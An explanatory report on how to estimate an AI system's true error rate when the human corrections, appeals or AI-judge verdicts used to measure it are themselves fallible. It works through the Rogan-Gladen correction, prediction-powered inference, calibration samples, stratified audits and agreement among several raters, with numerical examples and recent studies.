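# Estimating AI error rates when the human corrections are noisy

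## Why a record of corrections is not an error rate

An AI system's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. Measuring it directly requires knowing the right answer in every case, which nobody does for a system in daily use. Operators usually have only a record of how people reacted. A chatbot user may press a thumbs-down button, a doctor may change a line in a report that software drafted, or a platform may restore a deleted post after an appeal. Many people do nothing. People then divide the number of corrections by the number of answers and call the result an error rate.

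An error rate taken from a record of corrections can be far too high or far too low, because the people who correct the AI also make mistakes. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published an analysis of this problem in 1978. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models and the people who check them.

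The true error rate, e, is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and accuracy is 1 minus e. The recorded error rate, r, is the share of answers that people marked wrong or changed. A person's catch rate, s, is the probability that they correct a wrong answer (statisticians call it sensitivity), and their false-correction rate, f, is the probability that they "correct" a right one. A rater is anyone or anything that judges an answer, whether a user, an expert, a paid annotator or another AI model. Coverage is the share of the AI's answers that have any usable feedback.

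The reference standard is the verdict that evaluators treat as truth when they score a system, but it may contain errors too. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, used one listener's verdicts on 197 short clips to check its labels. Three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong on a second hearing.

### A thousand answers

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong, so the error rate e is 5%. Its user catches 60% of the errors and wrongly corrects 4% of the right answers. The user therefore fixes 30 of the 50 wrong answers, misses the other 20, and changes 38 of the 950 right ones. The log now holds 68 corrections, so the correction rate r is 6.8%. More than half of those corrections replaced a right answer.

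A less attentive user of the same AI might have a catch rate of 30% and a false-correction rate of 1%. This user fixes 15 errors and wrongly changes nine or ten right answers, about 25 corrections in all, so r is roughly 2.5%. The AI looks nearly three times as reliable, although it has not changed. A ranking of two products by corrections per thousand answers therefore partly reflects differences between their users.

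We can't tell from the count alone which kind of user produced it. A recorded rate of 6.8% could come from an AI that is wrong 6.8% of the time and has perfect users. It could also come from an AI that is wrong about 11% of the time, with users who miss four errors in ten and never change a correct answer, or from an AI that is never wrong, with users who needlessly change 6.8% of its answers. Statisticians say that the AI's error rate, e, is not identifiable from such data, meaning that no amount of it would be enough to determine e. Choi and colleagues reach this conclusion for the general case in which each answer gets a single fallible human verdict. If the users' s and f are known, a short formula gives e. Otherwise, the analyst needs further assumptions, repeated verdicts or a trusted review.

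Matters get worse as the AI gets better. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in the example, so a small slip rate on the large pile outweighs a good catch rate on the small one. Here is the first user again (s of 60%, f of 4%), paired with AI systems of different quality:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right answers "corrected" | Recorded error rate | Share of corrections that are mistaken |
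|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 24 | 26.4% | 9% |
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 15.2% | 21% |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 56% |
| 10 | 6 | about 40 | 4.6% | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% | 100% |

The recorded rate r is too low for a poor system, because missed errors outnumber mistaken corrections, and too high for a good one, because the reverse is true. When the true error rate e is near 9%, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel and r equals e. With this user, r never falls below 4%, however good the AI becomes. An update that cuts e from 5% to 1% lowers r by only about a third, so a manager watching the log might conclude that the update was barely worthwhile.

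Users are usually right, but that does not make the record an error rate, because a rater's overall accuracy does not reveal s and f, the two numbers that matter here. The first user gives the correct verdict on 942 of the 1,000 answers, while a user who never corrects anything gives the correct verdict on 950. Choi and colleagues make this point about AI models that judge other models' answers. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have come close to the same score.

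### How a record goes wrong

Corrections and errors come apart in three ways: the verdict is mistaken, the verdict is missing, or the AI's answer influenced the verdict.

Users' verdicts can be mistaken. A user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may "correct" an assistant that said Canberra, and another user with the same belief may accept "Sydney" from an assistant that got it wrong. Other corrections have nothing to do with errors, as when someone changes the date in an AI-drafted email because the meeting has moved. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta on moderating online content, gives similar examples from professional moderation. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, because new evidence arrived, or because its policy changed, and none of these reasons shows that the original removal broke the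 rules in force at the time.

A missing verdict is less visible. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong closing time for a pharmacy and they never go back to press the thumbs-down button, the log looks the same as if they had been satisfied. The estimated error rate therefore depends on how we treat answers without a verdict. Suppose users correct 68 out of 1,000 answers and explicitly approve 100, so that coverage, the share of answers with a verdict, is 16.8%. Corrections are 6.8% of all answers and about 40% of those with a verdict, but neither figure is the true error rate in this example. Few users leave feedback, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that whether they do depends on how good the answer was, so the answers with verdicts are not a random sample.

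Missing feedback can distort an estimate of accuracy more than mistaken feedback does. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate users, then tried to reconstruct from their feedback how accurate each of 18 AI models was in each of 20 academic subjects. Simply counting the feedback gave estimates that were off by about 15 percentage points per subject on average. Replacing every mistaken verdict with a correct one reduced the error only to about 11 points, and filling in the missing verdicts as well reduced it to zero. The relative size of the two effects reflects the study's design, since the simulated users gave a usable verdict on fewer than 3% of answers outside the three subjects each of them knew.

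When automated systems remove posts, users can appeal, but the reversal rate covers only decisions that somebody thought worth contesting. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU contested with them. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears such disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. There is no reason to expect uncontested decisions to be wrong as often. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts wrong removals at about one in ten of all removals on Facebook and Instagram. The differences between these three figures don't measure the effect of who appeals, because the figures cover different decisions. Meta's is worldwide and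 covers only its own removals, while the Commission's spans many platforms and includes action against accounts.

The number of successful appeals has the opposite defect: it misses errors, because many people with a good case never appeal. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, and that nobody outside Meta can tell how many there were.

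Agarwal and colleagues accept that appeals give a poor estimate of the error rate and propose using them to set a minimum. In their hypothetical example, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. If the reversals were deserved, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it could claim to have kept that promise only if more than a third of its reversals were undeserved. The minimum can be far below the true error rate, so a low count of reversals doesn't show that the removals were accurate.

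The Digital Services Act, the EU law that governs appeals against moderation decisions, requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators for automated moderation but doesn't specify how to calculate them. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned. It would then have an incentive to grant fewer complaints, which would raise its score without making its moderation more accurate, just as an inattentive user makes an AI look more accurate by missing its errors.

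Influence is the remaining way for a record to go wrong, and the hardest to see from the log. Suppose a clerk checks invoices that software has already read. On one smudged scan the total could be 1,370 or 1,870, and the software has filled in 1,870. The clerk would have typed 1,370 into an empty box but, seeing 1,870 already there, reads the smudge as an eight. Experiments on how well people catch AI errors have to separate this influence from inattention.

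A similar problem arises within institutions. Agarwal and colleagues note that the staff who review appeals and the people who audit decisions share the platform's policy, training and tools with the system that made the decisions. If all of them misread a rule in the same way, wrongful removals survive both the appeal and the audit. Reversals then fall and measured accuracy rises, so the two figures seem consistent. An internal figure such as Meta's one in ten could be wrong for this reason, even though it doesn't depend on who appeals.

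### Noise and bias

Random noise makes the number of corrections vary from batch to batch. If the first user corrected 68 of the last thousand answers, the count for another thousand from the same AI might be 60 or 77. Bias shifts the count in one direction and stays the same from batch to batch. More data reduces only the random noise. With 100 answers, the usual 95% margin around a recorded rate of 6.8% runs from about 2% to 12%, and the true rate of 5% is well within it. With a million answers, the margin shrinks to between 6.75% and 6.85%, so the figure looks authoritative even though the true rate is well outside the margin.

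Even purely random slips by the rater bias the count. A careful rater who gets 4% of verdicts wrong, on wrong and right answers alike, catches 48 of the 50 errors and wrongly corrects 38 of the 950 right answers, which makes 86 corrections and an r of 8.6%. The slips do not cancel, because there are 950 chances to slip in one direction and only 50 in the other. Choi and colleagues show that collecting more verdicts of the same kind cannot remove uncertainty about the raters. Removing it requires studying the raters themselves, for instance on a calibration sample, a small set of cases with trusted verdicts.

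### Errors and matters of taste

All of this assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. That holds for naming the capital of Australia but not for writing the opening line of a condolence letter, where one user makes the AI's draft more formal and the next makes the same draft warmer. The log records both edits as corrections, so there is no single error rate e to estimate from it. The count still measures something, perhaps how much work people put into making the text their own, and a company may reasonably want to lower it. One could also estimate the share of drafts a particular person would change, but this gives a separate rate for each person.

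Much work falls in between, and a written rule can move a case from one side to the other. Agarwal and colleagues call a removal wrong if it conflicts with the platform's own policy at the time, given the same evidence, and they say that this is not a judgement about what people should be allowed to post. But rules still leave hard cases. Davy recounts that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish proper accuracy measures and not to use reversal rates as a substitute. Facebook answered that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy finds this unconvincing because the company already used such measures internally.

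The objection has some force, but not enough to support Facebook's position. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 decisions are plainly wrong and competent reviewers disagree about another 30. The error rate is then between 4% and 7%, depending on how many of the disputed decisions count as errors. An evaluator can honestly publish that range.

### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of work provide evidence on the gap between r and e. Mathematical results show what an analyst could infer under stated assumptions about the raters, and when no amount of data would be enough, but they do not show whether real users meet those assumptions. In a simulation, the researcher sets the truth in advance and can check an estimate against it, although the simulated users are only as realistic as the researcher made them. Records of real feedback show what people do in the course of their own work, but there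 is usually no trusted verdict to compare it with.

Researchers can measure s and f directly by planting known errors in an experiment, but participants may be more or less alert than they would be at their jobs. Adjudication, a later review that decides who was right, uses real cases and corrections. Because it is expensive, reviewers often check only the cases where somebody disagreed, so they miss the errors that everyone accepted. Experts also get some cases wrong, as do the people who write answer keys for AI benchmarks.

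## Correcting the record when the users' own error rates are known

An operator who knows how often users catch errors, and how often they change right answers, can work back from the recorded error rate to the true one. Corrections come from two sources. Wrong answers make up a share e of the total, and users correct a share s of them. Right answers make up the other 1 − e, and users "correct" a share f of those. Adding the two gives the recorded rate:

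r = s·e + f·(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the 1978 paper on disease screening. In that setting, r is the share of people who test positive and e is the share who have the disease. The numerator removes the corrections that users would make even if the AI were never wrong, and the denominator allows for the errors they miss. In the example of the thousand answers, r is 6.8%, s is 60% and f is 4%, so e is 2.8% divided by 56%, or 5%, which matches the true rate.

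The formula gives only a total. It can't show which 38 of the 68 corrections were mistaken, or where the 20 missed errors are.

### Small mistakes about f

In practice, s and f are estimates, and the result depends heavily on f. Suppose the true f is 4% but the operator believes it is 3%. The formula then gives an error rate of 6.7% instead of 5%. If the operator believes f is 5%, the formula gives 3.3%. Misjudging f by one percentage point therefore shifts the estimated error rate by about a third.

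Mistakes about s matter much less here than mistakes about f, because s applies only to the 50 wrong answers while f applies to the 950 right ones. If the operator puts s at 50% instead of 60%, the estimate rises to 6.1%, and at 70% it falls to 4.2%.

The formula can also give impossible estimates. If users correct 35 of the next thousand answers, r is 3.5%, which is less than f, and the estimated error rate is −0.9%. This can happen by chance when the AI is nearly perfect, or because f is lower than the operator thinks. Rounding the estimate up to zero gives a valid rate but hides the possibility that f is wrong.

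Ravikumar (2026) ran into this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses and counted how often they named something that was not in the catalogue. An AI judge decided whether each title had a match, and Ravikumar checked the judge against 201 verdicts by a person. For films, three of the four corrected error rates came out below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration sample, which contained only three film titles that were missing from the catalogue, but the published figures suggest that f was the cause. The judge made one mistake on the 43 film titles in the sample, rejecting a title that did exist, which puts f at one in 40, or 2.5%. Three of the four recorded rates were lower than that (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%), so this one mistake was enough to make their corrected rates negative.

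If s is known, a record with no corrections can still limit the true error rate. With a catch rate of 20%, finding no errors in 1,000 answers would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which an AI judge reported an error rate of 0%. The paper concludes that such a figure puts no limit on the true rate without data from people. That is too strong as a general rule, but it holds for this batch because s is unknown. The paper's figure of about 20% is the share of *kinds* of failure that the judge noticed, while the formula needs the share of individual failures.

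The correction fails when s equals f. Users then correct right and wrong answers equally often, so the record would look the same whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero. When s is merely close to f, a small mistake in f can still throw the estimate far off. If a user catches 10% of errors and wrongly changes 4% of right answers, a true error rate of 5% gives an r of 4.3%. An operator who believes that f is 3% would then estimate the error rate at 19%, and one who believes that it is 5% would get −14%.

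### The margin of error

The uncertainty in the estimate has three sources: the number of recorded answers, n; the number of wrong answers used to measure s, which we can call m₁; and the number of right answers used to measure f, m₀. If the samples are independent, the variance is approximately

Var(e) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + e²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

The first term in the brackets is the noise in the record, the second is the uncertainty about s, and the third is the uncertainty about f. Dividing by (s − f)² magnifies all three when users are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

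Suppose the operator has 10,000 recorded answers and a calibration sample of 100 wrong and 100 right answers. In the running example, where the error rate is 5%, the standard error is then about 3.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about f accounts for 97% of the variance, so even unlimited user feedback would leave the standard error at about 3.4 points.

The operator could instead ignore the users and have the same trusted reviewers check 200 answers drawn at random. The resulting estimate of the error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which makes it more than twice as precise as the corrected record for the same number of trusted verdicts.

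Because f matters most, the best division of the 200 calibration verdicts is about 177 on right answers and 23 on wrong ones, which lowers the standard error somewhat, to 2.7 points. Matching the direct check would take about 600 verdicts.

Even this comparison flatters the correction, because it assumes that the operator already has a supply of answers known to be wrong. Finding 100 of them among real answers, at an error rate of 5%, means checking about 2,000. Those 2,000 checks would by themselves give the error rate to within half a point. (Planting known errors avoids the search, as experiments on how well people catch AI errors do.)

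The correction is therefore a poor use of new verdicts for a single AI system that is usually right. It makes more sense when somebody has already measured s and f and the figures can be reused, for instance on each new version of the system. Much of the recent evidence on whether such reuse is safe comes from work on AI judges.

### AI judges and the same algebra

An AI judge is a language model that marks other models' answers right or wrong, far more cheaply than a person could. It makes the same two kinds of error as a user, so the same formula applies. But the terms are reversed, because research on AI judges usually treats a *correct* answer as the thing to detect. "Sensitivity" there means the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, which is 1 − f in this report's notation, and "specificity" means the probability that it rejects a wrong one, which is s.

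*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the correction in simulations with a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Each trial had 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of trials. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's two kinds of mistake canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it in close to 95% of trials at every level.

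They then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, using the human votes as the reference standard. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Correcting for bias can also make a ranking worse, because the correction adds noise. This noise can do more harm than the bias, particularly when the calibration sample is small and the judge is good. Lee and colleagues checked how often each method put the six models in exactly the right order. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw verdicts never did and the corrected ones did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw verdicts gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration instead of 10%, the corrected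 verdicts did better than the raw ones, at 75% compared with 61%.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human verdicts to check the model directly. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time, and accuracy just above that level is enough only when the model being judged is right about half the time. For a model with a 5% error rate, the judge must be correct about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

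### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the calibration sample only to estimate the rater's error rates. If the sample is drawn at random from the AI's answers, it also gives a direct estimate of the AI's error rate, which other methods use.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the error rate in the record, measures how far the record is off in a random sample that reviewers have checked, and subtracts the difference. Suppose reviewers check 200 random answers and find 10 wrong (5%), while users had corrected 14 of the same 200 (7%). The record overstates the error rate by 2 points in the sample, so subtracting 2 points from the record's overall rate of 6.8% gives an estimate of 4.8%. This method doesn't require the users' own error rates, s and f.

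With mediocre raters, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the reviewers' 5% and adds only a fraction of the difference between the rate in the full record and the rate in the sample. The fraction depends on how strongly corrections correlate with errors. In the running example, the best fraction is about 0.4, so the estimate is 5% + 0.4 × (6.8% − 7%), or 4.9%. If corrections are unrelated to errors, the best fraction is zero and the method reduces to the direct check.

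Maximum likelihood is another method, and it gives nearly the same estimate. It picks the values of e, s and f that make the combined data from the record and the calibration sample most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a constrained version of this method, which can also let the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.

For the running example, the approximate standard errors are as follows, with 10,000 recorded answers and 200 trusted verdicts in each case:

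| Use of the 200 trusted verdicts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 wrong and 100 right answers | 3.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 random answers | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 200 random answers | 1.7 |
| Direct check of 200 random answers, record ignored | 1.5 |
| PPI++, 200 random answers | 1.4 |

Plain prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the record. The user's verdict is wrong on 58 answers in a thousand, while the AI is wrong on only 50, so it is harder to estimate how far off the user is than how often the AI is wrong.

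Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that the two are equally precise only if the rater is perfect. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood are equally precise, and no method of this general type is more precise.

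They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, for Claude Opus 4 against three other models. There were between 414 and 494 votes for each pair, and they used a random 10% of them for calibration. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Both were weak at predicting the human votes: s − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals behaved like this:

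| Method | Width of the 90% interval (percentage points) | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | narrow | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the models |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 | slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 | close to 90% |

A win rate must be between 0% and 100%, so an interval 76 points wide gives very little information. It contains the true rate mainly because it covers most of the possible values. The calibration samples had only 40 to 50 votes, which is a hard test for any method, but a team evaluating a new product might well have no more than that.

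### How much a rater can save

Better statistics can only partly make up for a weak rater. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a rater is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can use its verdicts to reduce the number of trusted verdicts needed by more than half, however many verdicts the rater gives. The limit applies to random samples of right-or-wrong verdicts from any rater, including a paid annotator.

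How much precision a rater can add depends on how strongly the rater's verdicts correlate with the truth. That correlation can be low even for a rater who is nearly always right, if most of the verdicts approve right answers. The user in the running example is slightly less accurate than the AI (94.2% against 95%), so the limit applies, but the actual gain is smaller than the limit allows. With the user's record and PPI++, 200 trusted verdicts give about as much precision as 260 would alone.

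In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than a factor of two only where leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit is also higher when the judge's task is easier than the model's. Checking a proposed city route for closed roads is easier than finding the route, so a rater may make far fewer mistakes than the AI. If the rater makes half as many, the largest possible saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

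Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model, and compared how many human verdicts were needed to calibrate the judge with how many were needed for an equally precise direct check. On MMLU-Pro, calibrating the judge took fewer human verdicts in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, it never did. The largest reduction, about 30%, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, calibration needed four times as many human verdicts as the direct check.

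These figures favour the judges because they assume that judging is free and that examples of right and wrong answers are already available. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judges, the best of the six pairs saved money if a human verdict cost more than about 9 cents, and the worst if it cost more than about $21.55.

The comparison was with the simplest alternative, a direct random check. The same study shows that a direct check can be improved without a judge.

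### Choosing which answers to check

In a stratified audit, the operator sorts the answers into groups, or strata, using something known about every answer. Reviewers check a random sample from each group, and the operator weights each group's error rate by the group's size. Sorting helps if it separates answers that are usually right from answers that are often wrong.

Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, but this did not bias the estimates, because the confidence scores only determined the groups and the error rates came from the reviewers. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with 200 labels taken from the exam's answer key, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.46 points when each group was sampled in proportion to its size. An ordinary random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8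 points, so the improvement was modest.

Dividing the 200 labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points, much worse than not sorting the answers. Most of GPT-5.5's answers had high confidence, so equal division used many of the labels on small groups that hardly affected the total. Reviewers who concentrate on low-confidence answers make the same mistake.

Users' corrections can also define the strata for a review sample. In the running example, users corrected 680 of 10,000 answers, and 44% of those answers were wrong. About 2% of the 9,320 answers they left alone were also wrong. If reviewers check 40 of the corrected answers and 160 of the others, the standard error is about 1.2 points, lower than any in the first table above. The operator doesn't need values for s and f, and mistaken corrections only make the strata less effective at separating wrong answers from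 right ones.

Most of the checks in this design go to answers that nobody corrected. Reviewers will find only three or four errors in these 160 checks, but uncorrected answers contain 200 of the system's 500 errors, and a review limited to corrected answers would miss all 200.

### Reusing s and f elsewhere

The main reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that its correction can be reused when the AI changes. Prediction-powered inference corrects for the average gap between the record and the truth, and that gap depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the user in the running example records 15.2%, which is 4.8 points too low. Suppose the operator measures this gap and then switches to an AI with an error rate of 5%, for which the user records 6.8%. Adding the old 4.8 points gives 11.6%, more than double the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 5%, because the user's s and f have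 not changed.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where half of the model's answers under study were right, but the share of right answers in the calibration sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout. It also works with a calibration sample deliberately chosen to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

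All of this assumes that the catch rate s and the false-alarm rate f stay the same when the AI changes, but they probably won't. A catch rate is an average over easy and hard errors. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and users catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 60%. An update then removes all the obvious errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the catch rate falls to 30%. If f is still 4%, users now correct 4.65% of outputs. An operator who still uses a catch rate of 60% would estimate the error rate at 1.2%, less than half the true figure.

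*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this among AI judges. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge was passable at telling Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.38) but barely better than chance with Gemma's (0.09). Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Applying Rogan–Gladen with the same s and f for both models made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points lower. The 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points lower, excluded the true difference.

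No method worked well with such a poor judge. Measuring s and f separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was three times the true gap.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a corrected estimate also report the judge's s and f, the difference between them, and how much that difference varies across models, all with confidence intervals. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On the mathematics questions, the judge performed similarly enough on the two models to pass the check, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

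Changing the subject matter can have the same effect as changing the model. Ravikumar's judge was wrong about 2% of film titles, 8% of local businesses and 22% of toys, so its error rates for films would have been useless for toys.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one sample apply to the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a language model to decide whether comments from different reviewers were similar. In a calibration sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs were comments from two human reviewers, but the calibration sample included no such pairs. The paper calls the assumption that the rates apply to them plausible but untested. Adding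 a small sample of human pairs to the calibration would have tested it.

If the operator knows what makes errors easy or hard to catch, they can partly solve the problem by measuring s and f separately for each kind of answer, correcting each group and adding the results. But each group needs its own calibration sample, so much of the saving from reuse disappears.

### When the trusted verdicts are wrong too

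So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they catch 90% of wrong answers and wrongly fault 2% of right ones, making them much more accurate than the users. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewers would mark 45 wrong answers and 19 right ones as errors. A direct check would put the error rate at 6.4% on average instead of 5%, and a larger sample would not correct this.

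Using these reviewers to calibrate the users doesn't avoid the problem. Nearly a third of the answers that the reviewers call wrong are right, and users rarely correct those. If users and reviewers make their mistakes independently, the users' catch rate appears to be 43% instead of 60%, and their false-correction rate appears to be 4.3% instead of 4%. Putting these figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an error rate of 6.4%, the same rate the reviewers would have reported on their own, because the formula now estimates how often the reviewers would call an answer wrong, including when they are mistaken.

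In an appendix, Choi and colleagues explain how to correct for the reviewers' errors. The reviewers are raters too, so the same formula applies to them, and (6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives 5%. Using it requires first measuring the reviewers' catch rate and false-correction rate against verdicts more trustworthy than theirs. Those measurements add uncertainty that checking more answers cannot reduce. Knowing the reviewers' rates is also enough to recover the users' true s and f, provided that users and reviewers make their mistakes independently and don't tend to be fooled by the same answers.

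An operator can't keep checking each group of reviewers against another, so at some point it can pay a panel of experts to judge a small sample and treat their decisions as final. Sometimes the panel's decision is correct by definition, as in a competition where the judges' decision is final. In other cases the panel may be wrong, and its errors carry over into the final estimate. These errors matter more when the AI's own errors are rare. A panel that wrongly faults 2% of right answers adds about one percentage point to an error rate of 40%, but it makes an error rate of 1% look almost three times as high.

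If the reviewers' error rates are unknown and each answer has only one verdict, the true error rate is not identifiable, as with the users' corrections at the start. Several verdicts on the same answer help, because the pattern of agreement among reviewers can reveal something about their error rates even when none of them is trusted.

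## Inferring error rates from agreement among several raters

When several raters label the same cases, we can infer how often each rater is wrong from how often they agree, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of the cases. Whether this works depends first on how many quantities are unknown and how many independent equations the labels provide.

Suppose an AI spam filter and a user each label the same messages as spam or legitimate. Five quantities are unknown: the share of messages that really are spam, the share of spam that the AI misses, the share of legitimate messages that it flags, and the same two error rates for the user. The AI's overall error rate e is the average of its two error rates, weighted by how common each kind of message is. The record shows how often both flagged a message, neither did, only the AI did, or only the user did. Those four shares add up to 100%,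 so they give only three independent equations. Three equations can't determine five unknowns, so e is not identifiable, however long the record is.

Each extra rater adds only two unknowns but roughly doubles the number of possible patterns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of methods from medical testing, gives the general count for R raters as 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 equations.

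| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 3 |
| Two raters | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two groups of cases | 6 | 6 |

Three raters are also the minimum when there are more than two possible labels. With four labels, two raters give 15 equations for 27 unknowns, while three raters give 63 equations for 39 unknowns.

The AI counts as one of the raters only if its output is a label. When it writes free text, the raters mark each answer right or wrong, and e is the unknown share of wrong answers. Estimating e then requires three raters besides the AI.

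These counts rely on conditional independence, the assumption that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real raters often violate it, because the same cases fool many of them. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) counts 2^(R+1) − 1 unknowns for R raters when their mistakes may coincide in any pattern. Three raters then give 15 unknowns and still only seven equations, and adding more raters doesn't help because the gap widens with each one.

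### Making do with two raters

Data from only two raters don't provide enough equations to estimate both raters' error rates, so the analyst needs another source of information. A calibration sample can supply one rater's error rates. Some analysts instead treat one rater as perfect, which attributes every disagreement to the other and overstates that rater's errors.

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, assumes that neither rater ever marks a correct answer as wrong. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 answers. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first rater found 12 of the second's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The first rater's 30 errors should then be 60% of the total, so there are about 50 errors, including 12 that both raters missed.

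Even a low rate of false corrections greatly inflates this estimate. If each reviewer also wrongly corrects 4% of the 950 right answers, their lists grow to 68 and 58 entries, with only 13 or 14 in common. The same calculation then gives about 290 errors instead of 50.

Many organisations send only the flagged cases to a second reviewer, and then to a third. Walter and Irwig point out that adding reviewers in this way never produces enough equations to solve for the unknowns, since each new reviewer adds two unknowns and only one equation.

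Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, described a design in which two raters are enough. Both raters label cases from two groups, and the condition is more common in one group. Each group supplies three equations. If each rater's error rates are the same in both groups, the six equations have six unknowns: four error rates and two base rates. If the base rates are equal, the second group only repeats the first group's equations and the method fails.

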